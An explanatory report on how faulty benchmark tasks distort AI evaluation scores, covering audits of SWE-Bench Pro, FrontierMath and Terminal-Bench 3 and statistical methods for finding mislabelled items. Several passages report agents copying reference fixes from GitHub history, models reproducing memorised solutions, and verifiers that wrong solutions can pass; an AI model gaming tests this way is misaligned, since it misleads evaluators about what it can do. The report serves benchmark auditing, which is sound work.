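A task from the OpenLibrary project has a prompt that contradicts its tests. The task is to write code that formats table-of-contents entries as text, and the prompt specifies the format down to the spacing. The prompt's example has one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the prompt exactly fails.

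The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main defect in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. These defects are easy to overlook because an incomplete solution can pass the tests, leaving no failure to investigate.

### FrontierMath

Mathematics problems with a single final answer need only a simple verifier, but the reference answer can be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with three tiers of increasing difficulty and a fourth at research level. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June, after people had checked the flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives a higher final count, with errors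 in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The 42% covers the whole benchmark, unlike OpenAI's 59.4%.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models' scores rose across the board after the corrections, but their ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest scores on the corrected version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch doesn't give the size of the increase, but it could have been large on Tiers 1–3, where the update corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems. If each error had caused the verifier to reject the right answer, a perfect solver would have scored 57% on the original version, and a solver that gets 87% of problems right would have scored about 50%.

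The similar ranking suggests that the original scores are still useful for comparing models, even though they understated how much mathematics each model could do.

### How broken tasks come to dominate the failures

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are broken and reject every answer. A model that solves 80% of the 900 sound tasks fails 180 of them, along with all 100 broken ones. Broken tasks therefore make up 100 of its 280 failures, or 36%. In general, if b is the share of broken tasks and s the share of sound tasks that the model solves, the share of its failures that come from broken tasks is

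b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s))

With 10% of tasks broken, this gives:

| Sound tasks solved | Score | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Share of failures from broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 550 | 18% |
| 80% | 72% | 280 | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 145 | 69% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 109 | 92% |

The benchmark has the same 100 broken tasks in every row. They make up most of a strong model's failures because it fails few of the sound tasks. An audit of those failures can therefore find that most of the audited tasks are broken even when 90% of the benchmark is sound.

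Recent physics benchmarks illustrate the last row. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 cases from three benchmarks built from public sources. They attributed 148 to errors in the benchmark or its grader and four to the model. After the researchers excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading, average scores rose by 46 percentage points, to between 84.8% and 94.6%. Scores can rise that much only if far more than 10% of tasks are broken or misgraded, so the faults were common in these benchmarks as well as concentrated among the failures.

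Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the selection effect on ImageNet's validation set, where people have rechecked every label. The set contains 50,000 photographs, each labeled with the object it shows, and 11.1% of the labels are wrong. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on the set and found 1,892 images for which none of them predicted the given label. Among those with a clear verdict from the recheck, 61% had a wrong label.

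Guo's formula for this is θ = πc/f, where θ is the share of images failed by every classifier that are mislabelled, π is the share of all images that are mislabelled, c is the share of mislabelled images that every classifier fails, and f is the share of all images that every classifier fails. With θ = 61%, π = 11.1% and f = 3.8%, c is about 21%. The same calculation for correctly labelled images gives about 1.7%, so a mislabelled image was roughly twelve times as likely to be failed by every classifier. But for the other 79% of mislabelled images, at least one classifier gave the wrong answer that the benchmark expected. The classifiers had trained on ImageNet labels, so some may have learned the same mistakes.

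The effect also appears in benchmarks that keep only the items models fail. ImageNet-Hard contains images that a model could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops, and Guo found that 32% of those taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a model misclassified, but only about 10% of its labels are wrong. After the model filtered the images, people selected clear pictures of single objects, which probably removed many of the errors. The plausibly hard tasks in Terminal-Bench 3 also went through human review.

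### Scores above the ceiling

If no answer can pass a broken task, the highest possible score is 90% when 10% of tasks are broken and 70% when 30% are. But OpenAI reports that the best score on the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, well above 70%.

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means 587 passes. By the agents' count, 531 tasks are sound, so even a model that solved all of them must also have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks are sound, and the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The ceiling doesn't hold because "broken" doesn't mean "impossible to pass". If g is the share of broken tasks that a model passes, its score is

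(1 − b)s + bg

Low-coverage tests accept incomplete work, which accounts for some of these passes but not all. Even if the model passed every task whose main defect was low coverage (about 30 by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'), it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other defects by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

A model can pass an overly strict test if it happens to make the same choices as the original programmer, which is more likely if it saw the original code in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Given only the identifier of another task,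 Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task's description and fix, including line numbers. Such memorization raises a model's score most on broken tasks, where the description alone isn't enough.

OpenAI found less of this in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But agents with internet access could copy a fix instead of recalling it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 had accounted for almost 16 percentage points of its score on the 731-task benchmark. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models copied solutions from a project's commit history,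 the record of its past changes.

Defects that make some tasks too easy and others too hard shrink the gap between the scores of strong and weak models, even when the two kinds of defect are equally common. If 10% of tasks accept every answer and another 10% reject every answer, a model that solves a share s of the sound tasks scores 0.8s + 0.1. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks scores 86%, and one that solves 10% scores 18%. The score is accurate only for a model that solves half of them.

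### How benchmark authors have responded

SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026, is in effect a reply to the audit. Jeff Da, one of its two lead authors, also worked on the original benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642.

The repairs and removals affected 66% of the benchmark, but this figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 30%. In 228 of the repaired tasks, the main change was to the grading files or to a fact about the environment, such as which tests the verifier runs. Another 15 repairs reworded instructions without fixing any defect. Dan and colleagues found 190 tasks (26%) with unstated requirements, contradictions between prompt and tests, or insufficient tests. That is close to OpenAI's estimate from its agents' review, although the two teams defined their categories differently.

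When a hidden test checked behaviour that the instruction didn't state, the engineers added the behaviour to the instruction. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then implemented the edited instruction, and the edit went into the benchmark only if this implementation passed. The engineers generally removed tasks whose fault lay in the tests. They didn't rewrite tests to match an instruction, because that would change what the task measures.

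In one task, an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the tests expected "Sample", but agents that followed the instruction reported "Sample.app". No agent had solved the task. Once the instruction said to remove the extension, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved it. Every tested configuration had failed 18 of 27 tasks before the engineers repaired their instructions, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. The improvement is strong evidence that many of the original failures came from the tasks, because only the instructions changed and the hidden tests stayed the same.

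On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks and fails four. Each task is solved by at least one system, so none of the failures comes from an impossible task. The high scores may still overstate what the systems can do, since *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks accept a wrong solution.

The CORE-Bench developers also corrected their own benchmark, in which agents have to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found 15 errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts in CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks. Some of the errors were wrong reference answers, and some tasks were unsolvable. The researchers argue that they could hardly have found these faults earlier, because weaker agents didn't get far enough to run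 into them. According to Epoch AI, the SWE-bench developers have also fixed many environment faults over time, such as tests that need network access.

### Repairing only the tasks that one's own model fails

A developer who repairs a benchmark by inspecting its own model's failures can give that model an advantage, even if every repair is correct. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of which require a function name that the instruction doesn't give. Two equally capable models, A and B, each solve 72 of the 80 sound tasks. A also guesses ten of the missing names correctly, and B guesses the other ten, so both score 82%. A's developer then inspects A's failures and adds the missing name to the ten faulty tasks among them. A now passes those ten and scores 92%. B stays at 82%, because it had already passed those ten tasks and still fails the ten that A passed by guessing.

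The audit of SWE-bench Verified selected problems using only o3's failures, but OpenAI used the results to retire the benchmark and didn't publish corrected scores, so this bias didn't affect a ranking. The risk is greater for SWE-Bench Pro V2. Part of its review inspected failed runs by only two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and Opus 5 now leads the table. Other evidence suggests that the bias is small. Another audit compared the instructions, tests and reference solutions of all 731 tasks, so only 39 tasks came to the reviewers' attention through those runs alone. Kimi K3, whose runs weren't inspected, scores 97.5%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.5%. Dan and colleagues could test for the bias by checking whether the ranking changes without those 39 tasks.

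Inspecting only failures also leaves overly easy tasks in place. Corrected scores then rise, because the repairs turn unfair failures into passes but don't remove undeserved passes. Nadgir and colleagues therefore examined passes too. For each failed task, they checked whether the agent had done the work correctly. For each passed task, they checked whether the agent had reproduced the paper and computed the right quantity. For all tasks, they checked whether the agent could have copied the answer from an existing file.

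Another safeguard is to have models flag suspect labels and people decide whether to change them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes this approach for a benchmark that tests whether a system can pick the meaning of a word in context. A panel of models ranked 4,917 items by how strongly their predictions disagreed with the official label. Independent experts then decided the disputed items under a rule fixed in advance. Labels changed on 211 items, which made 190 of GPT-5.5's answers correct and five incorrect. The new labels did not exist when the model was trained, so it can't have memorised them.

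This procedure still misses any error that the models share with the official labels. Evaluators can estimate how many such errors remain by having experts check a random sample of all tasks without knowing which ones models passed. Ten faulty tasks in a sample of 100 would put the rate for the whole benchmark at roughly 5% to 18%.

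## What scores alone can show

Expert checks are slow, so evaluators want to learn as much as they can from existing scores. But they can learn little from those scores when every model fails a task.

### Zero passes in n attempts

If a model passes a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the pass rate:

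1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above this bound, n straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the pass rate | Where this number comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Epoch AI's average for each Erdős problem that Astra failed |
| 25 | 11% | Each puzzle size in the Apple study |
| 33 | 8.7% | iron-codex in Terminal-Bench 3 |
| 100 | 3.0% | Anthropic's example of when to suspect a broken task |

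Even a hundred failures only make a pass rate above 3% unlikely. Anthropic's advice to suspect the task at that point must rest on experience of how tasks go wrong, because the failures alone don't show that the task is at fault. For iron-codex, the upper bound on the pass rate applies to the average over all the agents that tried it, so an agent that made only three of the 33 attempts could have a much higher rate.

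Evaluators usually estimate pass@k from n attempts, x of which passed, with this formula:

1 − C(n − x, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no pass. With one pass in 25 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 20%. If none of the 25 attempts passes, the fraction is 1 and the estimate is zero for every k up to 25.

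This estimator is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true pass@k, but a single estimate can still mislead. A model with a 2% pass rate has a pass@5 of 9.6%, but in 60% of tests with 25 attempts it fails every attempt, and its estimated pass@5 is zero. Evaluators can also report an upper bound. After 25 failures, the pass rate could be as high as 11%, which would give a pass@5 of 45%.

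### Failures with a shared cause

The bound assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose a model passes a task half the time when a download server is working, and the server is down one day in ten. Its overall pass rate is 45%. If an evaluator makes one attempt on each of 25 unrelated days, the chance that all 25 fail is about one in three million. If the evaluator makes all 25 attempts on the same day, the chance is at least one in ten.

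Infrastructure problems caused all 18 failures on pipeline-tied-weights in Terminal-Bench 3, so these failures give no upper bound on the agents' ability. Had the agents themselves failed all 18 times, the upper bound on their success rate would be 15%.

A fault in the instructions also affects every attempt. If the tests require a function name that the description omits, the bound on the model's pass rate is correct for the task as written, but it doesn't measure how well the model programs. Testing more models doesn't solve this, because they all receive the same faulty instructions.

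### Ability, difficulty and a ceiling

Researchers can learn more by analysing many models and tasks together. *Item response theory*, which designers of exams such as the SAT use, measures students and questions on the same scale. Applied to AI, it gives each model an ability θ and each task, or *item*, a difficulty b. The model's chance of passing depends on the gap θ − b through the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it.

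Items also differ in *discrimination* (a), which sets how steeply the curve rises. A model one unit above an item's difficulty passes 73% of the time if a is 1 and 95% if a is 3. When discrimination is low, the curve is flat, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that even some strong models fail such items.

The last parameter is a *feasibility ceiling*, c, the highest pass rate that any model could reach, however able. A sound task has a ceiling of 1. If the verifier rejects every answer, the ceiling is 0, and if a solver has to guess an unstated detail, it lies somewhere in between. The chance of a pass is then

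P = c·σ(a(θ − b))

The curve for a multiple-choice item also needs a floor, since a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. Software fits the curves by searching for the values of all these parameters that make the recorded passes and failures most probable.

More than one set of values can fit equally well. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves each gap, and so each prediction, unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every a also leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts deal with this by fixing the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places whole benchmarks on such a scale and sets WinoGrande's difficulty to zero. That choice is harmless, but no choice of scale can solve the problem the ceiling creates.

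### Why responses can't separate impossible from very hard

Suppose that 100 models have all failed an item. If c is 0, the formula gives every model no chance of passing, whatever the difficulty, so it predicts the result perfectly. If c and a are both 1 and the difficulty is ten units above the strongest model, each model has less than one chance in 20,000 of passing, and all 100 fail 99.5% of the time. Raising the difficulty further brings this figure arbitrarily close to 100%. An impossible task and one that a strong enough model would almost always pass can therefore fit the data equally well.

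Every model can fail an item that isn't extremely difficult. Ten models whose abilities are three units below an item's difficulty would all fail it 62% of the time. If software reports a ceiling or a difficulty for an item that every model fails, that value depends on the limits and prior assumptions the analyst chose.

A few passes don't necessarily help. When every model is far below the difficulty, σ(x) is close to e^x, and the formula becomes

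P ≈ e^(a(θ − b) + ln c)

In this range, lowering an item's ceiling has the same effect as raising its difficulty. The table compares a sound item with one that no model can pass more than half the time, both with a = 1.

| Model's ability | Ceiling 100%, difficulty 5 | Ceiling 50%, difficulty 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% |
| 8 | 95% | 49% |

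An evaluator would need thousands of attempts to tell these items apart if their best model had an ability of 3, but only a few dozen if it had an ability of 8. Ho and colleagues had a related problem when they fitted curves with a fixed ceiling of 100% to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

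### Questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass

Response patterns are more useful when some models pass. In one question from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, a basketball player scores 14 points in one game and 4 in the next, though the 4 has to be worked out. The total is 18, but the official answer is 14. A strong model that adds correctly is therefore marked wrong, while a weak one may reach 14 by mistake. When better models fail a question more often than weaker ones, it is a sign that the answer key is wrong.

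*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) uses models' scores to find questions that may be flawed. Researchers who report only a model's average score assume that this one number captures its ability. If it does, models with higher totals must be more likely to pass every question, so results on each question should correlate positively with the total and with results on the other questions. Truong and colleagues rank questions by how badly they violate this pattern and pass the worst to experts. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws.

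Sound questions can also correlate negatively if a benchmark mixes two skills and the models that are good at one tend to be bad at the other. If every model fails a question, its correlation can't be calculated because the results are all the same.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the ceiling instead. They tested 114 models on seven benchmarks in which the model chooses between given answers. These include GPQA Diamond, multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and another mathematics set, and several that ask which of two or more responses is better. Their method has three steps:

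1. Estimate each model's ability from the items on which stronger models generally do better, and hold those abilities fixed.
2. Fit every item twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with the ceiling at 0. Because the formula includes a floor for guessing, a ceiling of 0 produces a curve that starts at the guessing rate and falls as ability rises.
3. Flag the item if the falling curve explains the responses better.

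They flagged 874 of 19,164 items. Among the top 200, 95% had a wrong label, leaving aside items where the best answer is debatable. If debatable items count as flaws, 81% of all flagged items were flawed, compared with 3% of the other 18,290. That is about 710 flawed items among those flagged and 550 among the rest, so the method found a little over half of the flawed items.

These figures measure agreement with another model, because people couldn't recheck some 20,000 items. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong after reading other models' arguments for and against each label. It was also among the 114 models ranked. Removing it barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out mistakes that GPT-5.4 shares with many of the other models. Land and Bikel reviewed the strongest cases by hand and found that GPT-5.4 detected many errors but sometimes defended a label they considered debatable.

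Much of the signal is available without item response theory. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models reject the official answer gave 91.5% wrong labels in the top 200. The method also needs a good number of models, as Land and Bikel showed by removing some of them:

| Number of models | Wrong labels among the top 100 items |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
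| 7 | 71% |

Land and Bikel's method can't distinguish a mislabeled question from a difficult one with a tempting wrong option. On the second kind, weak models guess and are sometimes right, while stronger models all choose the same wrong option. Land and Bikel suspect this explains the six questions they flagged in GPQA Diamond, whose wrong options were written to mislead non-experts. They counted every official answer in that benchmark as correct because they couldn't check the science themselves, so some of the six may be mislabeled.

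### When a unanimous failure is informative

Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel set aside the items on which all 108 text-generating models gave the same answer (the other six models only score responses). On 27 of these items, the models' shared answer differed from the official one. Land and Bikel read all 27 and judged 22 mislabelled, five debatable and none simply hard.

In Terminal-Bench 3, by contrast, 78 of the 125 all-fail tasks passed the checks for plausible difficulty. The format explains much of the difference. A model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question can still guess it, and 108 models guessing independently among four options would all miss about once in 30 trillion times. When every model fails such a question, something has therefore led them to another answer, and that answer is usually better. A model can't repair software by luck, so even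 a large group of models will all score zero on a programming task that is too hard for them.

This also limits how much auditors can use the method on agent benchmarks, because the method relies on weak models passing flawed items by chance. If the hidden tests reject every reasonable solution, weak and strong agents both fail, and no falling curve appears.

### Feasibility estimates from twelve models

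Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated a ceiling for each of 41,871 items in 11 benchmarks. They trained a neural network on the responses of 12 models to estimate the models' abilities together with each item's difficulty, discrimination, guessing floor and ceiling. The network correctly predicted 80% of unseen responses, compared with about 72% for the best conventional method of fitting the same curves. This accuracy at predicting passes and failures doesn't show how well the ceilings identify faulty items.

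Ceilings were lowest in GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, a set of questions that require scientific theorems. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks contain badly designed questions. That is doubtful because both are also among the three most difficult benchmarks in their analysis. Twelve passes or failures are little data for estimating four parameters per item, even when the network learns from all the items at once. On their scale, item difficulties rarely exceed 1 while the best models have abilities above 3, so a low ceiling or a flat curve is the only way to fit most of those models' failures. The same two benchmarks also have the lowest discrimination, as one would expect if the network's estimates of the other parameters reflected ordinary difficulty.

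Land and Bikel, whose data include models from 2026, flagged only 4% of the GPQA Diamond questions they fitted. This is also evidence against widespread faults in the benchmark. But their test detects falling curves rather than low ceilings, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Predicting failure from the task itself

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) applies item response theory to coding agents to predict which tasks an agent will pass, including tasks that no agent has tried. The method splits an agent's ability into one part for the model and one for the software around it, and predicts a task's difficulty from its description, files, tests and reference solution. Across pairs of one successful and one failed run on new tasks, the best predictors give the successful run a higher probability of passing in 76% to 84% of cases, depending on the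 benchmark, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Ge and colleagues' formula has no ceiling, so it treats a broken task as a very hard one. Two of their four data sources are SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI later reported many broken tasks in both. The predictor may therefore have partly learned which features go with faulty grading. On SWE-bench Verified, predictions improved noticeably when the researchers added information about the hidden tests. The experiment can't show whether this information helped because the tests reflect how much work a task involves or because they check details that the description leaves out.

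The handling of repeated attempts also matters. One analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 counts a task as passed only if the agent passed at least half of its attempts. A task that an agent solves in two out of five attempts is therefore recorded the same way as one it never solves, even though the two passes prove that the task is solvable. A second analysis uses every attempt, on the assumption that an agent's attempts at the same task are independent.

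Predicting a task's difficulty from its contents could still help with tasks that every agent fails, because the prediction doesn't rely on that task's own scores. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues object that other analyses based on item response theory infer a task's properties from the same responses that produced the score. An auditor could look for tasks that the predictor rates as easy but every agent fails. Ge and colleagues didn't try this, so nobody knows how many of those tasks would be broken.

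### What later models add

If a later model passes a task legitimately, the task has a solution that the verifier accepts, so earlier scores of zero were not caused by the task being unsolvable. But another failure would not prove that the task is unsolvable. People or AI systems solved twelve of the Erdős problems within about two months of Astra's failures on them, so those failures had shown very little about whether the problems could be solved.

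The pass has to be legitimate because an agent that tricks the verifier hasn't shown that the work can be done. A legitimate pass shows that the ceiling is above zero, but the task may still be faulty. If it requires an unstated parameter name, like the Django task that GPT-5.2 passed, its ceiling may be only a few percent.

Repeated failure makes it more likely that a task is impossible, but no number of failures proves it. How much more likely depends on how quickly models would be expected to solve the task if it were solvable. Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and that each new generation of models has a 50% chance of solving any given solvable task that is still open. After five generations without a pass, the chance that a task is impossible rises to 78%. If each generation has only a 5% chance, as it might on research problems, five failures raise it to only 13%.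 Scores on the task itself can't show which of these rates is right.

### The case for statistical screening

Screening is worthwhile for benchmarks where some models pass most items, because it takes very little work. Truong and colleagues' calculations take about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions and use results that evaluators already have. Reviewing all 19,164 items in Land and Bikel's analysis by hand, at ten minutes per item, would take about 3,200 hours.

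With the ranking, an auditor could examine the top 437 items one by one in about 73 hours. Roughly 405 of them would be mislabelled or debatable by GPT-5.4's verdicts, compared with about 30 in a random selection of the same size.

Correcting a benchmark can change conclusions about models. Among the models that Truong and colleagues compared on GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score to the second-highest after the invalid questions were corrected or removed.

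Scores on flawed items can also show which models to investigate. Land and Bikel found that one model trained to rate responses, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the flagged official answers on tests of which response is better, while similar models agreed with 38%. It might have seen those answers in training, or its developers might have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Its training data isn't public, so an auditor can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, but can tell which model and items to investigate. Benchmark maintainers can repeat the analysis whenever someone submits results for a new model, without running any model again.

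## How to check that an unsolved task can be solved

When every model fails a task, their scores can't show that the task has a solution. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues argue that a score of zero is evidence about models only after someone has checked the task. Their September 2026 audit of Terminal-Bench 3 checks every task that no agent had passed without cheating.

Benchmark authors need such checks because they are looking for tasks that models fail. In its call for tasks, the Terminal-Bench team aimed for a benchmark on which the best models would succeed at most 30% of the time. A faulty task helps meet that target as much as a hard one does. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) describes authors who start with a working prompt and delete words until agents fail. Bercovich is a co-author of the audit and a senior reviewer for Terminal-Bench 3.

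### The Terminal-Bench 3 audit

The audit uses records of 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials from the development of Terminal-Bench 3. The benchmark's first public release has only 74 tasks, so the audit's counts apply to the larger development pool, not the published benchmark.

The trials include 1,605 runs of reference solutions and 1,309 runs of empty submissions. A pass by the reference solution means little if an empty submission passes too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this fault in τ-bench, which tests agents on customer requests. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. For these tasks, the verifier checks only that the bookings stay the same, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. That gives it a score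 of 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

Agents had failed 125 of the 639 Terminal-Bench tasks on every honest attempt. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues checked the conditions below in order and gave each task the label of the first condition it met.

| Condition | Tasks | What the maintainers should do |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails. | 14 | Repair the solution, the verifier or the environment. |
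| Infrastructure caused at least half of the failed attempts. | 8 | Fix the environment and run the task again. |
| The only known way to pass is to satisfy a faulty verifier. | 4 | Redesign or remove the task. |
| The reference solution has run at least once and passed every time. | 78 | Keep the task as a "certified-unsolved candidate". |
| None of the above. | 21 | Leave the task undetermined until there is more evidence. |

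For the 21 undetermined tasks, the records contain no run in which the reference solution passed, but also no evidence that it is wrong. The share of the 125 tasks that are plausibly hard would be 79% if all 21 turned out to be sound and 62% if none did.

Each task gets only one label, so some faults are more common than the table suggests. A task with a broken reference solution and an unreliable network connection counts only as broken. A broken reference solution leaves no evidence that any answer passes, but it doesn't prove that the task is unsolvable, because its author may have made a mistake that a better solver would avoid.

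The audit gives two example tasks. The first, iron-codex, has a working reference solution. Infrastructure problems caused fewer than half of its 33 failures, and the median failed attempt produced 275,373 output tokens, so agents did a lot of work before failing. On the second, pipeline-tied-weights, infrastructure problems stopped all 18 attempts so early that, in effect, no agent has tried the task yet.

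### How reliable the 78 labels are

Of the 78 candidates, only 25 have at least two recorded runs of the reference solution, and the other 53 have one. A single pass proves that the verifier can accept an answer, but it is weak evidence that the verifier does so consistently. If we call a pass rate unlikely when it would produce the observed passes less than 5% of the time, one pass makes only rates below 5% unlikely. Two passes in a row make rates below 22% unlikely, and ten make rates below 74% unlikely. A verifier that sometimes rejects the reference solution will also reject correct work by agents. Bercovich recommends running the verifier hundreds of times and expecting no failures.

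Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also tested their own automatic panel of judges against labels assigned by hand on 53 disputed trials. The panel was unanimous on 48 trials, but its majority verdict matched the hand labels on only 41. Because it was divided on only five trials, at least seven of its 12 mismatches were unanimous. Agreement among automatic judges is therefore a poor substitute for a person's review.

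The other two checks are more reassuring. The researchers tried to overturn twelve of their labels and failed each time, although finding no errors in even a random sample of twelve would be compatible with an error rate of up to 22%. Raising or lowering the threshold for infrastructure failures from one half changed the labels of only one to three tasks.

### Pass rates of rejected tasks

The development records also include 555 submissions that the maintainers closed without adding them to the benchmark. An AI judge read each review discussion once and assigned a main reason for the rejection. The table lists several of these reasons and how often agents passed the tasks rejected for each.

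| Main reason for rejection | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|
| Not difficult enough | 64% |
| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 45% |
| Verifier open to abuse | 41% |
| Broken, or inconsistent between runs | 18% |
| Ambiguous or missing information | 17% |
| Verifier fitted too closely to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |

Pass rates show which tasks are too easy, but a low pass rate doesn't show whether a task is hard, ambiguous or broken. Agents had attempted 349 of the tasks that reviewers rejected, and about 42% of these had a pass rate of 20% or less. Accepting every task with a pass rate that low would have let in nearly 150 rejected tasks.

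For tasks that agents sometimes pass, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also measured difficulty by the smallest number of output tokens in any successful attempt. They compared 217 tasks with low pass rates, which they call genuine-hard candidates, with 129 more tractable ones. The median was 24,829 tokens for the first group and 12,388 for the second. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.750, which means that a randomly chosen genuine-hard candidate has a higher token count than a randomly chosen task from the other group 75% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that token count doesn't distinguish the groups.

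Part of this difference may come from using the smallest value. Tractable tasks have more successful attempts, so they have more chances to include one with an unusually low value. Suppose the values varied at random in the same way on every task. A tractable task with three times as many successes as another task would then have the smallest value 75% of the time, which matches the reported AUC. The values do differ between tasks, so this can't be the whole explanation, but comparing the same number of successes for each task would be a fairer test. The measure can't be used for all-fail tasks, which have no successful attempts.

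### What a reference solution leaves open

Bercovich finds that a verifier built around the reference solution instead of the instruction often rejects other correct answers. To test a verifier, he suggests temporarily adding hints to the instruction or naming the intended method there. If an agent then passes, the verifier accepts correct solutions that use that method. If the agent still fails, the evaluator should suspect the verifier. This test doesn't show whether a correct solution by another method would pass. To check that, someone who hasn't seen the reference solution has to write their own, as an engineer did for each edited task in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

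The task's author may also know something that the agent can't find out. If a task asks an agent to decrypt a file and the reference solution contains the key, the solution will pass every time. But if the key isn't in the agent's environment and the cipher is strong, no agent can get the answer by legitimate work. Bercovich wants the reference solution to start from the same information as the agent. For a task about a faulty server, for example, it should run commands to find the fault before repairing it. If it goes straight to the repair, it shows that the repair works but not that anyone could have discovered it.

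A reference solution may also run in seconds because its author has already worked out what to do, so its success doesn't show that a solver could finish within the time limit. Bercovich's standard is that someone who knows exactly what to do should be able to finish within the task's time and resources. Evaluators can check whether agents need more time or resources by running a budget sweep, which tests them at several different limits.

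Solvable tasks can also break after release. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, no longer worked because websites had changed. These faults lowered one agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 percentage points. A reference solution that passed at release would reveal such faults only if someone ran it again.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist covers these surroundings as well as the task. It has ten items on whether a task is valid, only one of which is an automatic reference solver. Others cover whether the prompt gives the correct versions of tools, whether outside services are available, whether the environment is free of data from earlier runs, and whether the official answer is correct. The checklist also calls for investigating surprising results in trial runs, since a task that looks easy but that agents always fail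 may be impossible. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in the tasks of seven and in the grading of seven.

### Reading the transcripts

Agents can fail a sound task during setup, before they reach the part that is supposed to be hard. The reference solution can't show whether this happened, because its author has already dealt with the setup. Evaluators have to read the transcripts of what each agent wrote and did.

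Bercovich advises running agents in batches of five and looking for what the failures have in common. The reviewer then compares the point where the agents failed with the difficulty the task's author described. If the author says the challenge is to find a subtle error in a calculation, but every agent loses marks for writing a dollar sign in a number field, the task needs repair. Bercovich also treats the same wrong answer from several agents as a warning sign. The agents may share a misconception, but they may also have read an ambiguous instruction in the same reasonable way.

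AI judges can speed up this work, but they make odd mistakes. One judge called an instruction insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall. Bercovich concludes that a human still has to read the transcript. He adds that the reviewer should be able to solve the task, because specialised language can make a poor task look good to someone outside the field.

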